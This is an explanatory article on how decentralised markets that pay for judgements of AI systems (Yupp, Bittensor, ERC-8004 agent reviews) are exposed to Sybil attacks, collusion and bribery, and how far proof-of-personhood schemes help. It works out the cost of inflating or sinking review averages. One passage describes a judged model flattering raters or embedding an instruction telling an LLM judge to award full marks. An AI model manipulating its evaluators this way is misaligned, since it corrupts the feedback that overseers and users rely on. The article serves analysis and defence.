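# Sybil attacks, collusion and bribery in decentralised AI feedback markets

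## How open markets pay for judgements of AI systems

A decentralised AI feedback market is a network in which anyone can earn money, usually in crypto tokens, by judging the output of AI systems. AI companies use these judgements to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's choices between answers steer what the model learns to produce. Websites turn the judgements into rankings, and some networks pay the people who run the AI systems according to the systems' scores.

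Many of these markets run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and no single owner can rewrite. Programs on the ledger, called smart contracts, release payments when set conditions are met. Joining requires an email login or a cryptographic key, either of which costs almost nothing to create. Strangers from anywhere can therefore take part, but their identities and number are unknown.

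### One round of payment

Suppose a network hands out 100 tokens a round. Half go to providers, who run the AI systems being judged, and half to raters, the people or programs that judge the output. Two providers, A and B, answer the same question, and three raters score both answers from 0 to 1. They give A 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and all three give B 0.3. The network averages the scores, which puts A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, and splits the providers' 50 tokens in that proportion, so A gets 35 and B gets 15. The raters divide the other 50 equally, about 16.7 each.

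Real networks differ at every step of this process. Some weight each rater's score by the rater's stake, which is the tokens that the rater or its backers have locked up. Some pay raters more when they agree with one another. In all of them, how much money one participant receives depends on a score that another submitted.

Yupp, a website that opened in 2025 and closed in 2026, paid ordinary users to compare chatbots. Bittensor, a blockchain network, splits the work between specialised roles. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI projects, describes these roles in general form. Miners supply the models, data or computing power, validators check what the miners supply, and delegators lock up tokens behind a miner or validator of their choice for a share of the rewards. Bittensor's miners are providers in the sense used above, and its validators are raters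 whose scores are weighted by stake. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, a public register where clients can leave reviews, so that a stranger can decide whether to deal with an agent.

### Open raters or contracted ones

The argument for letting anyone judge AI systems is that the companies that train them otherwise control the process. Such a company decides what counts as a good answer, writes the instructions for its raters and keeps the results to itself. a16z crypto's *Investing in Yupp*, which explains why the venture firm led Yupp's funding round, complains that outsiders can learn about models only from closed systems or from fixed tests with little connection to everyday use. Public rankings also have problems. Bankless' *Yupp* cites reports that LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between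 anonymous chatbots, let leading companies privately test several versions of a model before release. In an open market with many evaluators, no single company would define quality, and anyone could recount the votes on a public ledger. Lui and colleagues add that central control creates a single point of failure.

A central operator with contracted raters has considerable advantages. It knows who its raters are, and it can test them before hiring, slip questions with known answers into their work, and dismiss those who are careless. It can also hire for expertise. A physician's opinion of a medical answer is worth more than the opinions of many laypeople, and an open market has no obvious way to tell which of its accounts belongs to the physician. But everyone else has to trust the operator. Lui and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to decentralisation, warn that it does not by itself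 bring security, because participants protect themselves unevenly, which gives an attacker more places to start.

### Yupp

Pankaj Gupta and Gilad Mishne founded Yupp in June 2024 and opened it to the public a year later. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) reported that the site had more than 500 models at launch and backing from a16z crypto and more than 45 smaller investors. Gupta said that one user's feedback might be unreliable, but feedback from millions would add up to a strong signal.

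A Yupp user typed a question, which cost 50 credits, and saw two or more answers side by side. The user picked the better answer and ticked reasons for the choice. A digital scratch card then revealed a reward. Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* put the reward at 0 to 250 credits, with 1,000 credits worth a dollar. Each choice also produced a digitally signed record on a blockchain, according to Bankless. Yupp sold the data to AI companies and used it to build a public leaderboard, the VIBE (Vibe Intelligence Benchmark) score.

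The sums were small. If the cards averaged the middle of their range, a round cost 50 credits and brought in 125, a profit of 7.5 cents. The Tom's Guide reporter made $6 in about half an hour. Earning that much at this rate would have taken 80 rounds, so most of it probably came from a joining bonus. She estimated the return at $1 to $5 an hour.

Yupp's visible controls against people with many accounts were a Google login, payout caps of $10 a day and $50 a month, and a minimum balance for cashing out, which Tom's Guide gives as 5,000 credits and Bankless as 6,000. PaidFromSurveys' *Yupp.ai Review*, one tester's undated account and a weak source, adds a limit of six withdrawals a month. SiliconANGLE reported that better feedback earned more credits, which would offer some protection if the company could recognise better feedback. The Tom's Guide reporter, however, mainly noticed that she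 earned more when she ticked more boxes.

None of these measures checks that each account belongs to a different person. A monthly cap of $50 per account gives someone who wants $1,000 a month a motive to open twenty. Extra accounts were also free to open, and the PaidFromSurveys tester received 5,000 credits, nominally $5, on joining. Where the referral scheme was available, it paid the inviter another 5,000 credits once the newcomer had asked one question and rated the answers, so ten fake referrals a month would have earned the inviter the full $50. Cashing out could be difficult for honest users and account farmers alike. The same tester saw one payout method that valued 1,000 credits at only 20 cents, and at one point could not withdraw at all.

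a16z crypto nonetheless wrote that on Yupp "no one can manipulate the rewards or results." The signed records do not support so much. A signature shows which account expressed a preference and that nobody has altered it since. It cannot show that the preference was sincere, or that two accounts had two owners. Lui and colleagues make the general point about blockchains: a permanent record helps an auditor, but it does not stop anyone from feeding in bad data.

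Gupta's argument from large numbers has a related gap. Averaging removes independent errors but not coordinated ones, and collecting more votes makes a coordinated error look more reliable. If users like two models equally, and one party controls 4% of the votes and casts them all for the first model, that model gets 52% of the vote (half of the honest 96%, plus 4). With a thousand votes, those two points above an even split are barely more than one standard error, which is weak evidence of a real difference. With a million votes, the standard error shrinks to a twentieth of a point, so the same two points are forty standard errors and the false lead appears statistically secure.

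Yupp announced its closure on March 31, 2026. ChainCatcher's *The AI model evaluation platform Yupp will cease operations* reported that new conversations and registrations stopped the same day and that existing users had until April 15 to download their data. By then Yupp claimed more than 1.3 million users, presumably a count of accounts, and had several AI labs as paying customers. In his closing statement, which Infinity Compliance reproduces in part, Gupta said the company would return its remaining money to investors. The product had not won a large enough market, which he blamed on the direction of the industry: "The future is not just models but agentic systems." A model that works through tools, memory and outside services is hard to judge by voting between two paragraphs of text.

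In the newsletter post-mortem *Paid to use AI*, Nico agrees about agents and adds that the labs had moved their spending from broad consumer preferences to data labelled by specialists, many with doctorates. He also suspects that people enjoy comparing chatbots once or twice and then want a single one that works. His explanation for the labs' shift is that Yupp's data were useful but not essential. He does not say that the labs distrusted paid crowds, and neither he nor Gupta mentions fraud. Yupp's end is therefore evidence about demand for such ratings, but offers little evidence of how well the site resisted manipulation.

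### Four ways to move a score

The small network with providers A and B is enough to show the main attacks.

In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many accounts that appear to be separate participants. B's owner opens two rater accounts, and each gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. With five raters in total, the average scores become 0.42 for A and 0.58 for B, and B's income rises from 15 tokens to 29. The fake accounts also collect two fifths of the raters' pool, another 20 tokens, so the owner gains 34 tokens per round.

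In collusion, separate participants coordinate their reports for joint gain. Suppose the network tries to encourage care by paying only raters whose scores are close to the majority's. Two of the three raters agree to give every answer 0.8 without reading it. The third reads the answers, disagrees with them about B, and loses her share, so the other two receive 25 tokens each instead of 16.7.

Bribery brings in money from outside the network. An investor in B pays two of the original raters 5 tokens each to score A at 0 and B at 1. If the remaining honest rater gave A 0.7, the average scores become 0.23 for A and 0.77 for B, and B earns about 38 tokens. The investor has spent 10 tokens to raise B's income by 23.

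The judged model can also influence its judges directly. B's answer might flatter the reader or claim that experts have checked it. If the rater is an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of other models, the answer might include an instruction to award full marks. The resulting score is wrong even if every rater is a distinct person or program reporting its honest judgement, without bribery or collusion, so identity checks don't prevent the problem.

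### When an attack pays

Whether anyone will bother comes down to a comparison. An attack pays when

V > n·c + r·S + b + p·L

where V is what the changed score is worth to the attacker, n the number of accounts and c the cost of each, S the stake the attacker must lock up and r the cost of locking up one token for as long as the attack lasts, b the total of the bribes, p the chance of getting caught and L the loss if that happens. When success is uncertain, V shrinks in proportion to its probability.

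In the Sybil example, V is 34 tokens and there are two accounts, so with no stake and no penalties the attack pays if each account costs less than 17 tokens. Suppose instead that accounts are free but each must post 50 tokens, which the network confiscates from proven cheats. Then L is 100 and, ignoring the small cost of locking up the tokens for a round, the network has to catch the attacker more than 34% of the time to make the attack unprofitable. An identity check raises c, a stake requirement raises S and gives the network something to confiscate, and audits raise p.

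Attackers choose the cheapest method, so a defence that makes one method more expensive may only move them to another. For example, making accounts expensive does not deter a briber, who uses accounts that other people already own.

V is also hard to bound, because much of it can lie outside the network. A thousand questions on Yupp cost 50,000 credits, or $50 at the official rate, which ten joining bonuses would have covered. That would have bought fewer than a thousand useful votes, because the site chose the competing models somewhat at random and the attacker's own model would not always have appeared. Still, a company seeking customers or investors might value a higher place on a leaderboard at much more than $50. A rival who wants to discredit a ranking may even accept a financial loss, in which case V is whatever the rival is willing to spend.

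### From collusion to Sybil attacks

A payment rule that defeats every form of collusion also defeats Sybil attacks, in which one person uses many accounts. Anything one person can do with ten accounts, ten people can do by agreeing to send the same reports and pool the proceeds. The rule cannot distinguish the two cases because it depends only on accounts and reports. If no group of any size can gain by coordinating, one person with ten accounts cannot gain by coordinating them either. But preventing Sybil attacks does not prevent collusion, since ten real people could still conspire even if a perfect identity check eliminated fake accounts.

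Because the condition covers every group, the rule must withstand groups as large as the number of accounts an attacker can open, which may be a majority. It must allow for members who compensate each other, since an owner of ten accounts will accept a loss on one to gain on the other nine. It also cannot rely on conspirators betraying one another. A reward for informers may break up a ring of ten strangers, but a single person who owns all ten accounts won't inform on himself. Finally, participants must have no interest in the outcome beyond what the rule pays them, an assumption that fails if a provider, or a friend of one, holds a rater account.

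A collusion-proof payment rule can still reward Sybil attacks. Collusion-proofness means that ten accounts cannot earn more by conspiring than by behaving honestly, but a Sybil attacker gains whenever ten accounts earn more than one. For example, if a network pays every account a flat fee whatever it reports, no conspiracy can raise the total, but a person with ten accounts collects ten fees. Collusion-proofness therefore removes the incentive for Sybil attacks only if one person cannot gain by posing as several honest participants.

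*Prrr* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) studies smart contracts that pay outsiders, called publishers, to deliver a report. It defines a protocol as fair if a publisher's expected revenue, before the cost of producing reports, is proportional to the number of reports she generates and does not depend on how they are spread over identities. A publisher then gains nothing by splitting into several identities or by pooling with others. Something scarce has to limit the number of reports, and the paper uses computing work or stake.

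Chen and colleagues' protocol assigns each report a random value. The blockchain operator who includes the two highest-valued reports in the ledger earns the second-highest value, and the publisher of the top report earns the difference between the two. With values of 100 and 80, the operator gets 80 and the publisher 20. Chen and colleagues prove that, for suitably chosen random values, following the protocol is an equilibrium in which neither collusion among publishers nor fake identities are profitable, even though publishers may openly offer the operators bribes.

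### Work that a network can check

That result depends on valid reports being interchangeable, which ratings are not. In Chen and colleagues' model, the contract needs only one valid report, promptly, from any reporter. They explicitly exclude systems that average or poll many reports to reach an answer, as a rating market does.

Across the field, networks can check some things for themselves, such as whether a computer still stores a file or whether a program passes a fixed set of tests, but rely on validators to judge others. Among the projects that Lui and colleagues catalogue, Filecoin, which pays for file storage, uses cryptographic proofs that the host keeps the copies. The corresponding entry for Bittensor is a consensus procedure, which combines what the validators say. If enough validators lie, their answer becomes the consensus, whereas a storage host who lies fails the proof however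 many accounts he has.

Which of two chatbots wrote the better condolence letter is a matter of judgement and cannot be proved. Whether a rating can be checked depends partly on how much the network will spend. A medical answer may look like opinion to a layperson but be plainly right or wrong to a specialist, so a network willing to pay the specialist can check at least some of its ratings against hers. These checks make p greater than zero in the formula above. Where nobody knows the right rating, the network can penalise a rater only for disagreeing with the others, and that penalty would also fall on an honest rater among colluders.

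## Fake accounts in public reviews of AI agents

Peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another, guard against bad machines by giving the same job to several computers. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur pointed out that this precaution fails if those computers belong to one attacker. He argued that a large network of strangers cannot rule that out unless a trusted authority certifies each participant's identity.

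In Douceur's model, an account can be little more than a cryptographic key. Two strangers can prove that they are different people only by doing something that one of them could not have done alone. The network might therefore require each new account to solve a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a while. Such a puzzle tests only computing power, so if it is easy enough for an ordinary laptop, someone with a thousand times the computing power can pass as a thousand participants. The network must also test every account at the same time, because otherwise an attacker can use one machine to solve the puzzle for any number of accounts in turn.

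Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not help much. If an account can join once ten members vouch for it, an attacker with ten accounts can admit as many more as he likes. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal computing power can show a different account to each group of ten. In a network of 1,000 honest members, this gives him 100 accounts, each vouched for by ten honest members.

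Puzzles and vouching would work only if all participants had nearly equal resources, the network tested every account at the same time, and each new account needed more vouchers than there were attackers. Douceur thought no large network could meet these conditions. An authority could solve the problem, and some networks already rely on one implicitly. For example, a network that tells machines apart by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate those addresses. However, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur doesn't explain how an authority could ensure that everyone gets exactly one identity.

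His argument covers what a network can rule out, not whether an attack is worth the money. A puzzle that cost $10 to solve for each account would not stop a rich attacker, but it would make small frauds unprofitable. ERC-8004, the proposed standard for registering and reviewing AI agents, doesn't require a puzzle or anyone to vouch for a new account, so creating one costs next to nothing.

### What the registry records

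The ERC-8004 standard describes three registries, each kept by a smart contract. The Identity Registry gives every agent a numbered token, which its owner can sell or transfer. The token points to a file with the agent's name, services and contact addresses. The Reputation Registry holds the reviews. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no copy of it in operation by May 2026. That paper was the first study of ERC-8004 on several blockchains.

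A review consists of the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a value, the number of decimal places in that value, and two tags, in which the reviewer can write any text. The reviewer may also link to a document with details. In one review, shown in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), an agent on the Base blockchain scored 82 for "accuracy". According to the attached document, the reviewer looked at the agent's declared role and registration and "verified agent presence and responsiveness", none of which measures accuracy. Quicknode also shows a review from eleven days earlier that gives a different agent 97 for accuracy and describes the checks in exactly the same words.

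The rules on who may review an agent have become looser. In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent authorised a client to review it when it accepted the client's task. A later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) kept this permission as a digital signature and limited scores to 0–100. The contracts went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026, and the version that Xiong and colleagues examined has neither restriction. Any wallet (an account that its holder controls with a private key) can review any agent, and the score can be any whole number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, to which a decimal point is then applied.

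Under the one remaining rule, the contract rejects reviews from the agent's registered owner and from any operator the owner has authorised. But the contract compares only addresses, so the owner can create a new wallet, send it a few cents for fees, and write a review from there.

Requiring reviewers to get the agent owner's permission in advance would not have prevented this either, because an owner would have authorised his own spare wallets. He could also have refused permission to customers who seemed unhappy. But the requirement would have kept out strangers who wanted to ruin his score, which the live contract does not do.

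### Two ways to move an average

The registry does not store an official score. Its getSummary function returns the mean of whichever reviews the caller selects, and extreme ratings can easily shift a mean.

Suppose an agent has n reviews with a mean of m, so that their values add up to nm. One more review with the value x changes the mean to (nm + x)/(n + 1). An attacker who wants the mean to be t sets this expression equal to t and solves for x:

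x = (n + 1)t − nm

If an agent has 20 reviews averaging 80, an attacker can raise the average to 90 with a single review of 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290. The contract accepts it because nothing limits values to 100. The same formula works for lowering an average. The most-reviewed agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have taken it to zero. Extra honest reviews only increase the number the attacker has to enter, and no agent will ever have enough of them to push that number past 10³⁸.

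Now suppose the contract caps every value at v. The attacker adds k reviews, all with the highest value, and the mean becomes (nm + kv)/(n + k). For this to reach t, the surplus that the false reviews bring, k(v − t), has to cover the shortfall of the honest ones, n(t − m). The attacker therefore needs

k = n(t − m)/(v − t)

reviews, rounded up. With 20 reviews averaging 80, a cap of 100 and a target of 90, that is 20 × 10/10 = 20 reviews. At Base's median fee of $0.0027 per review they cost 5.4 cents. A single wallet can send all twenty, since the contract accepts repeated reviews of the same agent, and Xiong and colleagues found one wallet that had reviewed one agent 1,181 times. The cap does make the price rise with the number of honest reviews, but slowly: an agent with 2,000 reviews averaging 80 would take $5.40.

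When the threshold is near the top of the scale, it takes fewer fake reviews to push a score below it than to raise one to it. If the threshold is 90 out of 100, an attacker needs ten reviews of 100 to raise the average of 20 reviews from 85 to 90, but only two reviews of zero to lower the average of 20 reviews from 95 to below 90. Each zero has more effect because it is 90 points from the threshold, while a 100 is only ten points away.

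Honest reviewers can also distort an average by accident, because the standard lets the value represent anything. On Base, 730 reviews with values above 100 are tagged "revenues" and apparently record an agent's earnings in dollars, typically around 1,600. One such value would raise the average of the agent with 20 reviews from 80 to about 153. Filtering reviews by tag only partly helps, because reviews with the same tag can use different scales. The 19 Ethereum reviews tagged "review" mix scales of 0 to 5 and 0 to 100, so a 4 may be high praise or close to the worst possible score.

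The median, the middle value when the reviews are put in order, is a common remedy for extreme values. As long as there are fewer false reviews than honest ones, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest reviews, and a review of 290 has no more effect than one of 100. But against large numbers of ordinary-looking false reviews, the median may be no better than the mean. If all 20 honest reviewers gave 80, it takes 20 false reviews of 100 to raise either the median or the mean to 90. The median is weakest when honest reviewers are most divided. If ten of them gave 60 and ten gave 100, the mean and the median are both 80, but a single false review of 100 moves the median to 100.

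### 155,000 reviews

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, from the registries' launch to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 reviews. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had both a valid description file and a declared service.

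Of the 28,592 agents with reviews on Base, 11,800 had no link to a description file, so customers could not have learned from the registry what these agents did or how to reach them. Some may have had customers through a platform outside the registry, but the missing links are hard to reconcile with the idea that reviews come from people who looked an agent up, used it and reported back.

Very few reviewers offered evidence that they had used the agent. Xiong and colleagues searched the documents attached to reviews for proof of payment or a reference to a completed task. Among reviews whose document they could retrieve, 95.4% on Ethereum, 100% on BSC and 98.7% on Base had neither. Since reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, the researchers also checked payment histories on Base. Many agents there charge through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay per request in USDC, a digital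 token worth a dollar. Only 6.2% of Base's reviewers had ever sent USDC in the form that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the reviews. Some of the others may have used a free agent, or paid from one wallet and reviewed from another, so the test shows that most reviews lack support but doesn't prove that they are false.

Review fees are low, with a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. At these prices, all 155,000 reviews would have cost about $620. Xiong and colleagues used a score of 90 as an example of a threshold for trusting an agent, and report that one review with the highest rating lifts the median agent past it. Agents have an average of two reviews on Ethereum, about seven on BSC and about four on Base, so a fake review usually has few others to outweigh.

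The study compares this cost with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with at least one payment that it could trace, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a review. That ratio overstates the profit, because an attacker gains only the extra business that a better score brings, not the agent's total earnings. But a 1% increase in the median agent's receipts, or 0.7 cents, would more than pay for a review. In the comparison from the previous section, the attacker posts no stake, pays no bribes and loses nothing if caught, so the only costs are accounts and fees. The many agents that earn nothing have little to gain from a false score for now, though reviews bought today would still be there if customers arrived later.

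### Tracing wallets to their first funder

A new wallet cannot write a review until someone sends it money for the fee, and the ledger permanently records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues used these records to look for Sybil attacks. They traced each reviewer's first funds to their origin across all three chains, through other reviewers where necessary, and flagged reviewers whose funds came from a common source. Then they recalculated every agent's score without the flagged reviewers' reviews.

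| Findings of Xiong and colleagues | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with reviews | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with no reviews left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged reviews on a score, in points | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

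The last three rows come from the appendix. The main text gives different figures for the share of agents that lose all their reviews (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%), perhaps from another run of the analysis. In both sets, most of the agents with reviews on BSC and Base would have none left.

The significance of this result depends on whether a shared funder indicates a shared owner, and often it does not. Many people buy their first crypto tokens on an exchange and withdraw them to a new wallet, and the exchange pays all its customers from a few wallets. Two strangers who used the same exchange could therefore have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, but exchange wallets are usually ordinary accounts, and they describe no exclusion for those. The effect could be large. If 30% of Base's 3,073 reviewers were unrelated people who had withdrawn their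 first funds from one of ten exchange wallets, each wallet would link about 90 reviewers on average, and the method would flag all 900 or so.

Platforms could create the same false links. The study describes an account associated with the Nookplot project that registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. A platform that also paid its users' first fees would make them look like one person. Researchers could estimate how many links are innocent by applying the method to wallets of the same age that have never written a review.

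A result on Base adds to the doubt. The method flagged 92.6% of the 770 reviews there that claimed proof of payment, the same rate as for reviews without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the claims are worthless, since nobody verifies them. Yet they also matched 669 payment references to actual transactions, all but one of which went into the escrow account of the Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds a client's money until the agent has done the job. So about 600 of the flagged reviews cite a real payment. The reviewers may have been paying themselves, may have copied the details of someone else's transaction, or may have been real customers of a platform that had funded their wallets.

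The behaviour of particular groups of wallets is more convincing evidence of fake accounts than the totals. On Base, 80 wallets that had received their first funds through the same smart contract each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. Most had made exactly eight transactions beforehand. 80 independent customers would be very unlikely to behave this way. The method skips wallets funded by smart contracts, so it apparently leaves these 80 out of the flagged total. It can therefore miss fake accounts as well as flag real people. It would also miss an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source.

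The BSC percentages are based on only 76 reviewers, so the 59.2% that were flagged amount to 45 wallets. Twenty of these, all with the same funder, wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about 70 per agent and three quarters of all reviews on the chain. On their busiest day they sent one every 14 seconds. No human customers review at that rate, so the finding that automated accounts wrote most of BSC's reviews seems sound even if some of the other 25 flagged wallets were flagged wrongly. However, it may reflect the behaviour of only a handful of operators, and a single new one could change the percentages.

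On Ethereum, nine wallets with a common funder wrote 90 reviews of three agents, and 89% of these gave the top score of 100. That looks like promotion, as does the pattern across the whole chain, where flagged reviews raised the scores of the affected agents. The median increase was 11 points according to the paper's appendix and 7 according to its main text. Among agents with a working service, the increase was 15.9 points. These comparisons cover only agents that still had other reviews after the flagged ones were removed, which on Ethereum meant 164 agents.

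On BSC, the flagged reviews lowered scores by 9 or 10 points. This could be sabotage, but the group of twenty wallets gave a score of 70 in almost three quarters of its reviews. Giving every agent the same middling score would lower the average of any agent that other reviewers rated higher, even without any intention to harm it. For Base, the median reduction is 9 points in the main text but only 0.2 in the appendix. Mixed units may account for part of the reduction on Base, which has 2,946 reviews with the tag "trade" and a value of 0, and 957 with the tag "miner-vouch" and a value of 1. These look like answers to yes-or-no questions, but they count as very low scores when averaged with ratings out of 100.

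In their abstract, Xiong and colleagues write that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior". *AgentValve* (2026), a later paper on payments in AI markets, cites the same percentages but refers to "candidate coordinated campaigns", which is closer to what the evidence supports. Some of the campaigns are plainly real, but Xiong and colleagues' study cannot establish what share of the remaining flagged reviewers are fake.

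### Leaving the filtering to others

The designers of ERC-8004 never claimed that the raw average could be trusted. The later draft on Ethereum's website says that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents. On this account, the standard's contribution is to make reviews public in a common format, and the designers expected others to build systems that decide which reviewers to trust. The standard now requires a caller who asks for an average to supply a list of reviewers to include, according to Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation of a software library for the standard.

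This division of labour has some merit. If Douceur is right, no formula lets a contract tell people apart by their keys alone. A filter built into the contract would also be public and slow to change, giving attackers time to study it, whereas outside services can adapt and compete.

Xiong and colleagues reply that the expected systems for judging reviewers do not yet exist, and that any outside service has to start from the same unreliable reviews. They mention one partial exception, Helixa, which ignores the raw average and computes its own score for agents on Base, but this protects only its users. The requirement to name reviewers is also easy to satisfy without filtering anything, because another function in the registry lists everyone who has reviewed an agent. A careless programmer can pass on the whole list and get the unfiltered average.

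A careful programmer has to know which reviewers to include. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of the registry, found that reviews form a sparse network with little clustering, and that agents rarely review one another. Someone hiring an agent will therefore seldom recognise any of its reviewers. Judging reviewers by their own reputations has the same problem, since fake reviewers can recommend each other just as Douceur's fake accounts could vouch for each other.

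Xiong and colleagues gave their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back. In the October 2026 version, they still present their recommendations as changes for a "next revision". Quicknode listed the standard as a draft in May, and *AgentValve* still called it a proposed standard in October, so the proposers had apparently not adopted the changes by then.

The simplest recommendation is to give every tag a fixed unit and range and have the contract reject values outside it. This would prevent attacks that use a single enormous number and keep revenue figures from being mixed up with ratings. Xiong and colleagues would also replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. With that limit, the attacker in the earlier example would need twenty wallets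 instead of one, which would still cost only cents at Base's prices.

Another proposal is to require evidence of a real transaction with each review. This would exclude most of the reviews now on record. Later designs go further by building ratings directly from payment records. But an agent's owner can hire it from a second wallet, receive the payment himself and lose only the fees.

Two of the proposals aim to make fake reviews more expensive. One would require reviewers to lock up tokens, which they would forfeit if someone successfully disputed the review. Somebody would have to decide those disputes, which is hard on matters of taste. The other would weight reviews by how much money the reviewer has spent. This raises the price of influence, but an owner who pays himself gets most of that money back too.

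The paper also recommends a standard filter that caps the combined influence of wallets with the same funder. This would have neutralised the twenty wallets on BSC. However, customers of the same exchange would also have to share one allowance unless the filter recognised exchange wallets. An attacker with accounts at several exchanges would get a separate allowance through each.

Finally, Xiong and colleagues suggest that a reviewer's influence could depend on an attested identity, one that an outside party has confirmed. That would bring back the trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary, but he left open how the authority would make sure that nobody gets two identities.

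## Proving that each rater is a different person

Anyone who issues identities has to recognise people who come back for a second one. Proof-of-personhood methods do this by showing that each account belongs to a distinct human, ideally without revealing which one. They may rely on biometrics, a government document, vouching by acquaintances, or attendance at a test that everybody takes at the same time.

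### Iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Its enrolment device, the Orb, photographs an applicant's eyes and turns the pattern of the irises into a string of numbers. World compares this string with those of everyone already enrolled. If none is similar enough to count as a match, the applicant gets a World ID, a credential kept on a phone. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compares its own method with World's published one, which splits each string into fragments and gives them to different computers. The computers search the fragments together, and none of them sees a whole string as long as most of the operators are honest.

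Searching a whole population for a match is much harder than checking that a phone's owner is holding it, because every comparison is another chance of error. If the system mistook two strangers' irises for the same person's once in every 100 million comparisons, a newcomer compared with 18 million enrolled people would have a 16% chance of being wrongly rejected. World therefore has to require a very close match before rejecting anyone as already enrolled, which makes it easier for someone to enrol twice.

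Wang and colleagues measured that second error for faces. Volunteers who changed their appearance got past the duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts. At that rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 17% chance of succeeding at least once, so in Wang and colleagues' design, staff at the enrolment station limit the number of tries. Irises are more distinctive than faces, so World's rate is probably lower.

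Accurate matching is not enough either. An applicant could get two credentials by starting two enrolments at once, since neither search would find the other entry in the database yet. Or she could submit her real scan for the search and a string of zeros for storage, leaving nothing to match against next time. BioBind ties the stored entry to the searched one and cancels an enrolment if the database has changed since the search. World says it stores the same fragments it searched with, which would prevent the substitution. Wang and colleagues could not establish from World's published documents how it handles simultaneous enrolments, and they did not examine the live system.

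### One code for each service

A rating market must check that an applicant is enrolled and has not registered before, but it does not need her identity. The usual solution is a nullifier, a code that is always the same for a given person at a given service.

When a person enrols, her phone creates a secret number. To register with a service, the phone puts this number and the service's name through a one-way function, which outputs a code called the nullifier. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the service that the nullifier comes from an enrolled person's secret without revealing which person. If she tries to register again, the nullifier will be the same and the service will reject her. A different service's name gives an unrelated nullifier, so two services cannot compare their lists to find common customers. The proof can also include a message. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin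 Protocol*, a copy of an older World white paper, gives the example of a vote, in which the ballot question replaces the service's name and the voter's choice is the message.

If each rater in a market has one permanent pseudonym, the market can build up a record of how well she judges, but anyone who links the pseudonym to her once can read every rating she has given. If she has a new pseudonym for each question, nobody can use the pseudonyms to link her ratings to each other, but the market can't learn whom to trust. World ID 4.0, released in 2026, moves towards privacy by using codes that work only once, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. In either case, payments may still identify her, because the blockchain shows where a wallet's money comes from and where it goes.

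### Passports and acquaintances

Many passports contain a chip whose data the issuing government has digitally signed. The Block (2026) reported that ProveKit, a toolkit World released in September 2026, lets a phone prove that such a signature is valid without showing the document. However, a valid signature proves only that the document is genuine. A person with two nationalities can have two genuine passports, and someone who renews a passport usually gets a new number. The method limits people to one account only if the code that identifies each user comes from something that stays the same for life, such as a national identity number, which not every country issues.

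*Personhood credentials*, a 2024 proposal by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, would have an issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one credential, which they could use under a different pseudonym at every service. The proposal doesn't depend on any particular kind of evidence. The one-credential limit applies to each issuer separately, so a market that accepted credentials from five issuers would let some people open five accounts. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (2026), Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues build on this idea and aim to prove that a participant is "real, unique, and reputable". *Clear Human Web* (2026) would have a person vouch for every program that connects to a website.

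All these schemes, like most digital identity systems, rely on a trusted issuer. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) consider this reliance a weakness in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*. The alternative is to let members admit one another. Duniter, a system for creating currencies that pay every member a basic income, records who has certified whom. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes its rules, which restrict the shape of the resulting network and the timing of certifications.

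Delays between vouches slow an attacker but don't stop the attack. Suppose a newcomer needs five vouchers and each member may vouch once a month. An attacker with ten fake accounts can then add two more in the first month. At that 20% monthly growth rate, the attacker would have about 89 after a year.

Proof of Humanity, another such network, requires a deposit as well as vouching. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman explain in *Compressed to 0* that an applicant submits a video of herself with the deposit, and a member vouches for her. For several days, any member can challenge the application before an online court and take the deposit if the court agrees. Members have nevertheless taken at least one case of alleged sock puppetry to that court.

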